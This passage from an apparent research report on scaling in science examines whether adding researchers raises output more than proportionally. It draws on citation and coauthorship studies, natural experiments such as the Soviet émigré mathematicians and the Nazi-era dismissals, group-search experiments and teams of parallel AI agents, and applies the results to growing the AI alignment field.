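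Team size also affects the result. Suppose a field doubles while its average team grows from three people to four, and each person still appears on the same number of papers a year. The number of papers then rises by only half, which gives an ε of 0.58. The fourth person may make each paper better, but a count of papers doesn't measure quality. Larger teams in laboratory work could therefore partly explain the low values for prions and H5N1.

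### Quantum computing before and after its breakthroughs

Quantum computing is the most informative of the six cases because ε changed while the field was growing. The first references to the idea date from the late 1960s and 1970s. In 1982 Richard Feynman showed how quantum systems could do computation, and in 1985 David Deutsch published a proof that a quantum computer could in principle model any physical process. For roughly another decade, researchers had reasons to be interested but no tangible technical breakthrough, and papers grew in proportion to new authors (ε = 1.00).

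In the mid-1990s, Peter Shor and Lov Grover found algorithms that would let a quantum computer do certain tasks, such as factoring large numbers, much faster than an ordinary computer. Experimenters also demonstrated the first working implementations, using nuclear magnetic resonance. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that ε changed from 1.00 to 1.37 in about 1994 or 1995.

More people joined quantum computing before 1994, but their arrival alone did not raise the number of papers per newcomer. This seems to fit the view that a field needs shared methods before it benefits from growth, but the other side could also predict an ε of 1.00 in papers. The two sides disagree about whether the papers add up to progress, which counting papers doesn't measure.

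The later value of 1.37 also has several possible explanations. The new algorithms may have given researchers results they could build on, as the argument for shared methods implies. But better methods and more people may also have arrived together, as they did in the phage group. If a new method makes each researcher 1.5 times as productive, and excitement about it triples the number of researchers and of newcomers, the number of papers rises 4.5-fold. The fitted ε is then 1.37 even if the added people don't make one another more productive. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that the high values for nanotubes and quantum computing might reflect intense funding and media attention.

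A topic's popularity could affect the count even without new research. The quantum computing database consists of papers with a phrase such as "quantum computing" or "quantum computer" in the title, abstract or subject terms. A physicist who had studied trapped ions for years might start to mention quantum computers once the topic became popular, and their new papers would enter the count even though the work was much the same. For inflation, Bettencourt and colleagues collected papers that cited at least one of twelve articles and reviews published between 1981 and 1999. A paper from 2003 could qualify by citing any of the twelve, but one from 1983 had only the first few to cite.

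The timing of the change is also less certain than it seems, because the value of 1.37 applies only to years with about 1,000 or more new authors. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) counted 7,518 quantum computing authors from 1967 to 2005. If the two databases are comparable, the field gained 1,000 or more authors in at most seven of those years. The higher ε would then rest on at most about seven yearly data points, and the change may have come several years after Shor's algorithm.

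### New authors and active authors

The fit compares the number of papers in a field with the number of newcomers only, but people who joined years earlier also write papers. It can therefore give an ε far above 1 even if nobody's productivity has changed.

Suppose ten people join a field in its first year, twenty in its second, and ten more each year than the year before. Nobody leaves, and everyone writes one paper a year. In the tenth year 100 people join, and the field has 550 members who write 550 papers. In the twentieth year 200 people join, and the field has 2,100 members who write 2,100 papers. New authors have doubled and papers have risen 3.8-fold, so the fitted ε is 1.93, even though papers per active researcher have stayed at one.

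The result depends on how entry grows and how long people stay.

| Pattern of entry | New authors, year 10 and year 20 | Papers, year 10 and year 20 | Fitted ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by ten people a year, nobody leaves | 100 and 200 | 550 and 2,100 | 1.93 |
| Rises by ten people a year, everyone leaves after five years | 100 and 200 | 400 and 900 | 1.17 |
| Starts at ten and rises by 20% a year, nobody leaves | 52 and 319 | 260 and 1,867 | 1.08, later approaching 1 |

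When entry grows exponentially, the ratio of active researchers to newcomers soon becomes constant, at six to one in this example. Papers and newcomers then grow at the same rate, so ε is 1. If a field's entry is exponential at first and then steady, its fitted ε will rise from about 1 to a higher value, much as in quantum computing, even though nothing about its research has changed.

This distortion probably varies a lot among the six fields. Bettencourt and colleagues also fitted a model in which ideas spread like an infection, and used it to estimate how long people keep publishing on a topic and passing it on. The estimates range from about six months for cosmic strings to ten years for carbon nanotubes. The total number of authors on cosmological inflation grew almost linearly, rather than exponentially, for more than twenty years. The values of 1.32 for nanotubes and 1.28 for inflation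 could therefore be due in large part to people who joined early and stayed. Testing this would require fitting each year's papers to the number of people who published that year.

### When collaborators form one network

Databases also record coauthorship, which may indicate when separate groups start to work as one field. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) maps a network for each of eight fields, linking any two people who had ever written a paper together on the topic. Each network began as small, separate groups. In seven of the eight fields, these groups later joined into a giant component, a connected cluster that contains most of the field's authors.

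The exception was cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists in Utah claimed to have produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 871 papers by 1,637 authors up to 2005, but the average author never gained more collaborators as the field grew, and no giant component formed. They attribute this to the lack of solid experimental or theoretical proof that people could share. Quantum computing was similar at first. It grew slightly before the mid-1990s, but its members did not become better connected until the new algorithms appeared.

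*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) estimates how many authors a field had when its giant component began to form. It also measures how quickly links multiply as a field grows. The last column below converts that measure into the effect of doubling the number of authors.

| Field | Authors when the giant component began to form | Increase in links per author when authors double |
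|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | 4% |
| Prions | 61 | 9% |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 30% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 | 13% |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 16% |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 16% |
| String theory | 915 | 28% |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 28% |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 21% |

The sizes in the table are for the start of the process and include everyone who had published on the topic by then, even people who had already left. The largest cluster at that point held roughly 11% of the authors in quantum computing and 2% of those in sustainability science, according to the curve that Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted to all nine fields.

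Cold fusion eventually had more authors than eight of the nine fields had when their giant components began to form, so reaching a certain size doesn't guarantee that a field will form one. Across the nine fields, the number of authors at that point ranged from 18 to 6,285, which is too wide a range to predict the size at which a new field would form a giant component.

Growth in links between authors is an imperfect guide to returns. Among the six fields with both figures, ε tends to be higher where links per author grew faster, but carbon nanotubes had the second-highest ε and only the fourth-fastest growth in links. A giant component can also form for reasons unrelated to the content of research. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest in their 2008 report that postdoctoral researchers connect distant groups because they change universities every few years. They also mention that very large networks,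 such as all US patents, develop a giant component without being a single field, so they consider one probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

The figures also depend heavily on which papers an analyst includes. For carbon nanotubes, Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 25,464 authors up to 2005 in the 2008 report, but only 4,190 up to 2011 in the 2015 paper. For H5N1 influenza, the count rose from 1,281 in the report to 66,629 in the paper. The searches must have differed, because six more years of research can't explain either change. The figure of 18 authors for H5N1 therefore deserves little weight.

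#### A larger sample of topics

Eight or nine hand-picked fields can't show whether a giant component is a normal part of a field's development. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) used a larger and less selective sample of 189,000 condensed-matter physics papers from the preprint server arXiv. A computer program sorted the papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts, without using author information. Citron and Way then followed each topic's co-authorship network from 1992 to 2015.

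In 22 topics, separate groups first joined into a loose chain and then into a dense giant component, in which the average distance between authors shrank as more people collaborated. Another 17 reached only the loose chain, and the remaining 11, according to the list in the appendix, formed no giant component. Randomly chosen sets of papers behaved very differently, so collecting enough papers does not by itself produce the dense clusters.

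But many networks that stayed fragmented belonged to healthy areas of physics. Research on the mechanical properties of materials formed no giant component in 525 preprints, but it formed a dense one in 2,345 papers from the Web of Science, a much larger database of journal articles. Polymer physics formed a loose chain in the preprints and no giant component in 993 journal articles, more papers than cold fusion had. Citron and Way point out that an established field can lack a giant component, because some fields have few collaborations between groups and some databases cover only part of the work.

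The results also depend on how analysts count links. In all these studies, a link is permanent once two people have written a paper together. When Citron and Way removed links between people who had not written together again within two or five years, some giant components grew much more slowly or never formed. A five-year limit hardly affected the one in quantum computing.

These results greatly weaken the evidence from cold fusion. Its network may be fragmented because the field lacked shared results, but a sound field with the same number of papers could have a similar network. An analyst who checked whether AI safety researchers form a single cluster would learn something about who collaborates in the field but rather little about ε.

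### Subfields compared at the same time

In a single field's history, the effects of growth are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed. Comparing large and small subfields over the same period partly avoids this problem, because their researchers have similar computers and journals. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 851 subfields of physics, 767 of mathematics and 129 of economics, using each discipline's subject codes for papers. For each subfield, it totaled the papers and authors over about four decades.

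The study counted authors in two ways. "Unique authors" counts each person once in a subfield, however many papers they wrote there. "Author instances" counts every name on every paper, so someone with five papers counts five times.

| Discipline | ε by unique authors | ε by author instances |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1.036 | 0.877 |
| Physics, papers with at most ten authors | 1.091 | 0.980 |
| Mathematics | 1.074 | 0.962 |
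| Economics | 1.010 | 0.947 |

When size is measured in unique authors, all four values are slightly above 1. A mathematical subfield with twice as many authors as another has about 5% more papers per author. The difference is 2.5% in physics and under 1% in economics. The values also vary much less than those Bettencourt and colleagues found, which ranged from 0.78 to 1.37. This suggests that much of the variation among their six fields came from changes over time other than growth.

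An exponent below 1 in the second column means only that papers have more authors in larger subfields, because the number of author instances divided by the number of papers is the average number of authors per paper. In physics, a subfield with twice as many author instances has about 9% more authors per paper, partly because of projects such as particle colliders, where the average paper has about 18 authors. The exponent doesn't show whether those larger teams accomplish more per person.

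Even the small increasing returns in the first column may not be real. Someone who writes a paper a year in a subfield for ten years counts as one author with ten papers, while a visitor who writes a single paper also counts as one author. If people stay longer in large subfields, those subfields will have more papers per author even if nobody works faster. This might also explain why Dong and colleagues found lower exponents when they used one year of data at a time, a result they could not account for.

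Errors in identifying people push ε in the same direction. Dong and colleagues treated authors with the same surname and initials as one person. In a sample from one physics subfield, about 9% of the pairs they had matched were different people. Such mistakes are more likely in larger subfields, where more people share a name, and they make those subfields appear to have fewer authors and therefore more papers per author. The advantage in physics is only 2.5% for each doubling, so it would not take many such mistakes to remove it.

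People may also move to subfields where good problems are plentiful. Those subfields would then be both large and productive, and the effect of their good problems would look like an effect of size. Most of these distortions raise ε, so the safest conclusion is that the number of papers grows roughly in proportion to the number of people across established subfields.

Citations rise somewhat faster, with exponents between 1.09 and 1.16. An author in a larger subfield receives more citations on average, but that subfield also has more people to cite their work. The higher exponents therefore don't show that larger subfields produce better research.

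### Attention in very large fields

The number of papers could grow in proportion to the number of researchers while progress slows, if few new papers change what researchers rely on. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of this in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a subject publishes more papers in a year, its most-cited works are harder to displace, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well known, and new papers rarely become highly cited and are less likely to disrupt earlier work. A paper disrupts earlier work when later researchers cite it without citing what it was based on.

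The data that Chu and Evans (2021) released with their paper include two of the measures. One is the correlation between the rankings of a subject's 50 most-cited articles in two different years, which is 1 when the order hasn't changed. The other is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, which is higher when a few articles receive most of the citations.

A limit on how much people can read would explain the pattern. Suppose that each researcher writes two papers a year and has time to read 200. In a field of 300 people, 600 papers appear each year and the average paper has 100 readers, a third of the field. In a field of 3,000 people, 6,000 papers appear and the average paper still has 100 readers, but that is only 3% of the field. A new paper is then much less likely to become common knowledge within a year, so people who want to be understood by the rest of the field will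 cite the older works that everyone already knows.

If this is right, recombination becomes harder in large fields, because a smaller share of researchers know about any particular new result.

In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans write that their analyses cannot rule out another explanation for the same data, in which the passage of time drives both the number of papers and the concentration of citations. In that case, a small new field may explore many directions until it settles on a productive set of works, and those works may then support its growth.

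A field with a paradigm in Kuhn's sense would also have a stable list of most-cited works, since researchers who agree on the foundations will keep citing them. The list could stay the same for decades even if the field was solving its problems quickly. Chu and Evans's finding is therefore better evidence that new ideas have trouble getting attention in large fields than that ε is low there. The finding is least informative about young fields, where the most-cited papers may change quickly either because researchers are learning fast or because they have never agreed on the foundations.

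### Early and late work in a field

The broad subjects that Chu and Evans studied each contain many smaller fields at different stages. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) examined these stages directly in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, using about 1.5 million arXiv preprints that authors had labelled with one or more of 175 fields. They kept the 72 fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak well inside the period covered. They measured each field's share of all arXiv papers over time and divided the resulting curve into five stages, from creation to late decay.

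Papers from the creation stage had about two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in late decay. They combined more fields, 2.36 per paper compared with 2.05, and those fields were less closely related. Their authors had published in an average of 16.9 fields during their careers, compared with 7.9 for authors in the last stage. Disruption was highest in the creation stage and then declined steadily. Citations per paper peaked a little later, in the adoption stage, before the field reached its largest share of papers.

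This fits the idea that early researchers recombine ideas from distant fields and later ones extend existing work. The rise in citations between the first two stages is the closest thing in these studies to evidence that a young field's papers become more useful as it grows. As fields aged, their papers cited more and more earlier work on arXiv, which suggests that researchers had more to build on. But citations and disruption later fell, which implies that any such gains do not last for a field's whole life.

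Several of these differences may come partly from the database. arXiv opened in 1991 and Singh and colleagues counted only citations within it, so early papers had few earlier preprints to cite. A paper with very few recorded references tends to look disruptive regardless of its content. Teams have also grown in most sciences, so part of the increase from 2 to 4.5 authors would have happened even if fields had stayed at the same stage. Early papers also had more years to collect citations, but Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only citations from the first five years after publication.

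Singh and colleagues also measure "decay" as a fall in a field's share of arXiv papers. The number of papers on arXiv doubled about every six years, so a field that published the same number every year would lose half its share in that time. Late decay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were leaving or running out of problems. The sample also leaves out groups that never grew large enough to receive their own label, because Singh and colleagues chose fields that had risen to a clear peak.

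### The sizes these studies cover

Most of this evidence comes from fields that differ greatly from alignment in size or kind. The subjects Chu and Evans examined average more than 370,000 papers each. Their results may be a reasonable warning for machine learning as a whole, but a field of 300 people is far from the point where nobody can follow the literature.

The subfields in Dong and colleagues' comparison are much smaller. An average subject code covers about 1,150 papers over 38 years in their physics data, or 30 a year, and about 70 a year in economics. These subfields are good examples of modest-sized specialties doubling inside a mature discipline. They provide little evidence about specialties without agreed methods, since a subject usually receives its own code only after people recognise it as a specialty.

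Of the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied, cosmological inflation may have been closest to alignment in size. Bettencourt and Kaiser counted 3,410 authors on inflation over 25 years. If each stayed for about five years, as estimated from the infection model, around 700 were active at a time. But these authors shared general relativity, particle theory and standards for judging a calculation. Inflation was a new topic within an established science, so we could learn little about a preparadigmatic field from its ε of 1.28, even if the measure were sound.

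Quantum computing before the mid-1990s is a better match for AI alignment, because its researchers had a goal and some theory but no common framework. But it is a single case, and its ε of 1.00 relates papers to newcomers. Someone could fit the number of useful results to the number of people active each year in other topics at that stage, including ones that later disappeared. Deciding which results were useful would be hard, since that often becomes clear only after a field has settled on its methods.

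## Natural experiments in which researchers arrived or left

Publication records can't show whether newcomers make a field more productive or join it because it already looks promising. But researchers sometimes arrive or leave for reasons unrelated to the state of their field, such as the collapse of a government, a racist law or a death. Economists call such events natural experiments. If output changes in the research areas that gained or lost people through the event, but not in otherwise similar areas, the arrivals or departures are the likely cause.

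Arrivals and departures usually change the number of researchers by much less than a doubling, and few datasets are precise enough to show whether 1% more researchers raised output by slightly more or slightly less than 1%. Most of the studies therefore measure what happened to the people who were already there, which is easier. If returns are increasing, average output per researcher should rise when others join and fall when they leave.

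### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematics developed apart from the West. After a political campaign against the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin in 1936, his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian, and the authorities read the letters they sent abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States.

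Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in America before 1990. They compared those who had published in the same fields as Soviet mathematicians with those whose fields the Soviets had neglected. The émigrés added only about 1% to the number of American mathematicians, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans. In the ten fields where Soviet mathematics had been relatively strongest, the émigrés' share of American papers rose from almost nothing to about 12%.

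Americans clearly learned from the Soviet mathematicians. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

Yet the Americans who worked on the same subjects as the émigrés published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose fields were unrelated to it. That is about a third of the average American's output, but hardly anyone was so exposed. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

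The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote about 18% fewer papers in the top tenth by citations. People in the first ten years of their careers became much more likely to stop publishing. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided the decline in highly cited work, but they produced no more of it than before. They had chosen their collaborators, so the collaboration itself may not have protected them.

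Total output matters more than individual losses for the question of returns. Borjas and Doran used two methods to predict how many papers American mathematicians would have published each year without the influx.

| Papers per year | Predicted without the influx | Written by Americans | Written by émigrés | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

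The prediction for 1992–1999 extends each group's pre-1992 output by age. It suggests that the émigrés' papers replaced papers that Americans would otherwise have written. But the same method underestimates the output of the least exposed Americans by more than a quarter, so something else must also have changed after 1992. The prediction for the longer period uses data from all of 1978–2008 and removes only the estimated effect of overlap with the Soviets.

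On the longer-period estimate, the émigrés' own papers equal 5.7% of the predicted output, while total output rose by 3.8%. If we treat the émigrés as a 5.7% increase in research capacity, ε is about 0.66, with a 95% range from about −0.1 to 1.4. The study is good evidence that some Americans lost out, but this range is too wide to show whether American mathematics as a whole had diminishing, constant or increasing returns.

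The number of research jobs also hardly grew. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, and the number at the better-ranked departments fell. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, and all refused. Many émigrés must therefore have taken posts that Americans would otherwise have held, so the event changed who did mathematics in America much more than it changed the number of people doing it.

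### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new German government passed a law to remove Jews from the civil service, which included the universities. Joint Data Center's *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, a review of research on the consequences, reports that about 2,400 of the roughly 133,000 German Jewish émigrés who had fled by 1944 were academics. Economists have studied both the German universities these academics left and American research in their fields.

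Fabian Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Some departments lost several people in 1933 and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how well the remaining scientists were working. If colleagues make one another more productive, those who stayed in the depleted departments should have published less. Waldinger found no evidence that they did, even in departments that had lost very distinguished scientists.

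Suppose a department of 20 loses five people and the other 15 carry on as before. Its output falls by a quarter, in proportion to its size, so ε is 1 within the department. But comparing departments can't detect benefits that reach the whole field. A theorem helps researchers at other universities as much as its author's colleagues, so when the author stops publishing, both groups lose equally and the difference between departments stays the same. The people who stayed may also have gained equipment or influence that made up for the loss of their colleagues' ideas.

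Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal to doctoral students but not to professors, who depended instead on good co-authors, whether nearby or not. Beginners who haven't yet built a professional network rely on whoever is nearby. If a field recruits faster than it gains good supervisors, newcomers may therefore do worse than earlier cohorts, even if established researchers notice no difference.

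Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, studied how émigré chemists affected patenting in the United States. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, they chose chemistry because chemical inventions are unusually easy to protect with patents, which makes patents a good measure of them. The émigrés had difficulty finding posts because antisemitism was common in American universities.

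Moser and colleagues compared the research fields of émigrés with those of other German chemists. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to grow in America, so Moser and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase.

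A small number of arrivals produced a large effect, but this is weaker evidence for increasing returns than it first appears, because the émigrés raised output mainly by attracting people to these fields. Data on individual inventors showed that the increase came from researchers who were new to the fields. Inventors who had already been working there did not become more productive.

This distinction greatly affects estimates of ε. Suppose ten émigrés join a field of 100 and attract another 21 people, and everyone produces one patent a year. Output rises by 31%. Counting only the émigrés as added researchers gives an ε of 2.8, but the true value is 1, because 31% more people produced 31% more patents. If the other 21 would otherwise have invented something in another branch of chemistry, part of the gain in the émigrés' fields was offset by a loss there.

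### Crowding and spillovers

Borjas and Doran found that arrivals hurt established mathematicians with similar skills, while Moser and colleagues found that arrivals of chemists increased the output of whole fields. These findings can both be true, because output can rise across a field even when some researchers in it do worse. The average established researcher did not become more productive in either study. The main difference between the two cases is that more people could work in the chemists' fields, whereas mathematicians competed for a nearly fixed number of posts.

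New arrivals bring knowledge that established researchers can use (spillovers), but they also compete with them for jobs, money, journal pages and readers (crowding). Crowding differs from the duplication in Jones's model because two people can compete for one job even if their work doesn't overlap. Spillovers and crowding can both be strong at once, and a study that measures only their sum may find no effect.

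Suppose a field has 100 posts and each researcher produces one result a year. Twenty equally able newcomers arrive with methods that make everybody 10% more productive. If funders create 20 new posts, output rises from 100 to 132 and ε is 1.5. If the number of posts stays at 100, the newcomers displace 20 of the original researchers and output rises only to 110. The 80 original researchers who remain produce 88 results. A study of the original 100 would therefore find a 12% fall in output, even though the newcomers made everyone who remained more productive.

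Crowding is worst for people whose skills most resemble the newcomers', and these are often the people who could learn most from them. In American mathematics, fields far from Soviet interests faced little competition but also had little to learn from the Soviets. Only 5% of the references in the ten most American fields were to papers in fields that the Soviets dominated. Established researchers would benefit most from newcomers whose knowledge they can use but who don't apply for the same jobs.

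Journal space may have been limited as well as posts. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis in other countries, some of which had received almost no émigrés. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were larger where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published more in journals shared with the rest of the world. Measures of these two factors together explained about 80% of the differences in losses between countries. With only ten countries, this evidence is suggestive at best. If it is right, mathematicians lost journal space to Soviet competitors who never emigrated.

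Borjas and Doran add that new work enters a field's shared knowledge only if leading researchers find time to study it. More salaries and journal pages don't give those researchers more time, so competition for their attention may persist even in a well-funded field.

### When a leading scientist dies

A prominent researcher can also affect who enters a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It used a program that groups papers by their words and subject terms to find the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Before a death, papers appeared at similar rates in the two groups of subfields.

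After the scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the earlier papers, so total output rose by around 5%, though this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Five years after the death, the added papers by non-collaborators fully offset the collaborators' decline.

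The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly. According to the working-paper version by Azoulay and colleagues, the additional papers were more likely to come from scientists who had not previously been active in the subfield. These papers dealt with the subfield's central topics, but the growth came almost entirely from papers that cited none of its earlier literature.

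Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders entered more after the death of an especially accomplished scientist, which suggests that they had been reluctant to challenge such scientists. Entry was weaker where the dead scientist's key collaborators could limit access to grants or journals. There is also suggestive evidence that it was weaker in more coherent subfields, meaning those that relied on a narrow set of techniques or ideas or whose members formed a tight network of collaborators.

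The last finding complicates the argument that researchers should agree on methods before their field grows. Shared techniques may discourage people who would bring something different, so waiting for agreement could make the field harder for them to enter. But the outsiders who entered these subfields came from other parts of a science with common standards, so people could tell whether their work was good. The rise in highly cited papers might not happen in a field without such standards.

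This study also doesn't show that fewer researchers produce more, because each subfield lost one person and gained contributions from many others. Those contributors may have written fewer papers on their previous topics, in which case biomedicine as a whole gained less than the subfields did.

### Shared collections of biological materials

Crowding is less of a problem with resources that many people can use at once. Biologists keep cell lines, bacteria and other research materials in public collections called biological resource centres, which check the materials and send samples to any laboratory that needs them. Without such access, researchers have to redo work that others have already done, as Furman and Stern (2007) note in *A Penny for your Quotes?*

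A collection's contribution is difficult to measure because people are more likely to deposit materials that were important anyway. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern addressed this problem by studying materials that moved from private collections to a public centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They tracked citations to the papers that first described these materials, before and after the move, and compared them with citations to similar papers. Citations to the original papers rose after the move. Stern told MIT News that access reduces the cost of the next generation of results and makes them more precise.

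In this case, the original discoveries became easier for other people to use, but the discoveries themselves stayed the same and no new researchers arrived. This is good evidence that institutions can strengthen spillovers, as the phage group did by agreeing on seven viruses. Citations overstate the gain if laboratories switched to the public material from an equally good alternative.

A shared collection could also raise ε. Suppose each laboratory deposits one new material a year, and each deposit saves every other laboratory one day of work. Each laboratory then saves 9 days a year in a field of 10 laboratories, and 19 days in a field of 20. The effect stops growing once there are more materials than a laboratory can use. In a field that works on AI models, similar resources might be datasets, trained models or software for running experiments.

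### Established fields and a young one

The sizes of these effects are very weak evidence about ε in alignment, because none of the events took place in a field like it. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and chemists can test whether a new compound works. Azoulay and colleagues describe their setting as normal science in Kuhn's sense and warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently. Quantum mechanics was quickly changing physics in Germany between 1925 and 1938, but physicists could still settle many disagreements by experiment.

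The findings on crowding are easier to apply to alignment, because crowding comes from limited resources, not from a field's maturity. If a training programme doubles the number of people who want to do alignment research while the number of jobs stays the same, it will mostly change who gets the jobs. If employers create more jobs but the new researchers all need advice from the same 20 people, the programme will mostly change who gets the advice. The evidence from chemistry suggests that a few respected arrivals can attract many others when there is room for them, though this makes the field larger without making each member more productive.

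The evidence on spillovers is harder to apply to alignment. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades, on different problems and with different techniques, so in some ways they resembled two of alignment's competing schools. Once they could communicate, Americans began to use Soviet results within a few years, because a proof that is valid in one country is valid in the other. Researchers from two alignment schools could still disagree about whether each other's work had proved anything, even if they worked in the same building.

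## Experiments that add people or AI agents to a problem

Experimenters can choose how many people work on a problem and how much they tell one another, whereas nobody chose how many mathematicians left the Soviet Union. But experimenters have to use small problems that a computer can score immediately, such as finding the highest point on a hidden map. Most experiments keep the group size fixed and vary only what members share, so their results are better evidence about what makes an added searcher useful than about ε. AI agents, meaning language models that can run code and work through long tasks on their own, have made it easier to vary group size, because a researcher can put one, ten or a hundred copies of an agent on the same task.

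### How much a group should share

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) asked groups of six people to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of complexity. According to the review *Collective minds*, some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The partially connected groups reached more complex compounds, including some that no fully connected group found. People tend to copy whoever is doing best, so when everyone can see everyone else, the whole group soon follows one line of discovery. The most complex compounds combine products from two separate lines, and the pairs kept both lines going long enough to join them.

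In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for a hidden peak. Each person saw the choices and scores of a few neighbours in a network. Some networks let a discovery reach everybody in a few steps, while others required many more. People who shared did better on average than people who searched alone. The fast networks also did better than the slow ones, even though the map had features that earlier researchers expected to favour slow communication.

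Both findings can be right if the best amount of sharing depends on the problem. Someone who copies a neighbour's position on the map gets its full value, but a group that only copies its best compound may lose an ingredient it needs later. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review covering laboratory and modelling work, reports that an intermediate number of connections can be best. People's solutions become alike when there are too many connections, and nobody combines them when there are too few.

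Neither experiment tested what happens when a group grows, but a simulation in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* varied group size. Even when everyone could learn from everyone else, the accumulated culture grew with the logarithm of the number of people, so returns diminished.

In an experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, how far inventions accumulated also depended strongly on what players could see of each other's work. Some could see which resources another player had combined to make an item, while others had to work out part of the combination themselves. Researchers face the same difficulty when a paper reports a result but omits the code or data needed to reproduce it.

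### More entrants in a contest

Contests show what added searchers achieve when they share nothing. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011). They did not assign the number of competitors at random, so their evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. When there were more competitors, each had a smaller chance of winning and tried less hard, which lowered average performance. But it also became more likely that at least one competitor would find an exceptional solution. On problems where it was hard to tell which approach would work, this second effect outweighed the loss of effort and the best result improved. On more predictable problems, the loss of effort was the larger effect.

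Adding competitors helps more when the quality of their solutions is uncertain. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of ten scores is then 1.54σ above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87σ above it, so the additional ten competitors improve the best result only if the mean falls by less than 0.33σ. If everyone's solutions are about equally good, σ is small and a slight loss of effort cancels the gain. Returns diminish even if nobody reduces their effort, since going from 50 competitors to 100 adds only 0.26σ.

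### Copies of the same AI agent

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sharing notes and adding agents on 12 tasks, including writing formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Each agent worked for 12 hours, either alone or in a team whose members could read and post notes on a shared forum, and a program scored every attempt. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks and the ε implied by going from one agent to ten.

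| Task | One agent | Team of ten | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising a mathematical proof | 3.5 | 23.2 | 0.82 |
| Inferring underground structure from gravity data | 9.5 | 22.3 | 0.37 |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | 0.18 |
| Attacking a web browser | 3.75 | 5.40 | 0.16 |

By this measure, ε is below 1 on all 12 tasks. The value of ε depends on the scoring scale, as it does for computer chips and corn, and several of the scales are capped at 100 points.

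Comparing teams with independent agents avoids part of this problem. On the network task, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 on average, so about 17 of the team's 27 extra points came from having ten tries and the other 10 came from sharing. Sharing mattered much more on the proof task, where the average team of ten scored higher than the best of 100 independent agents (19.0).

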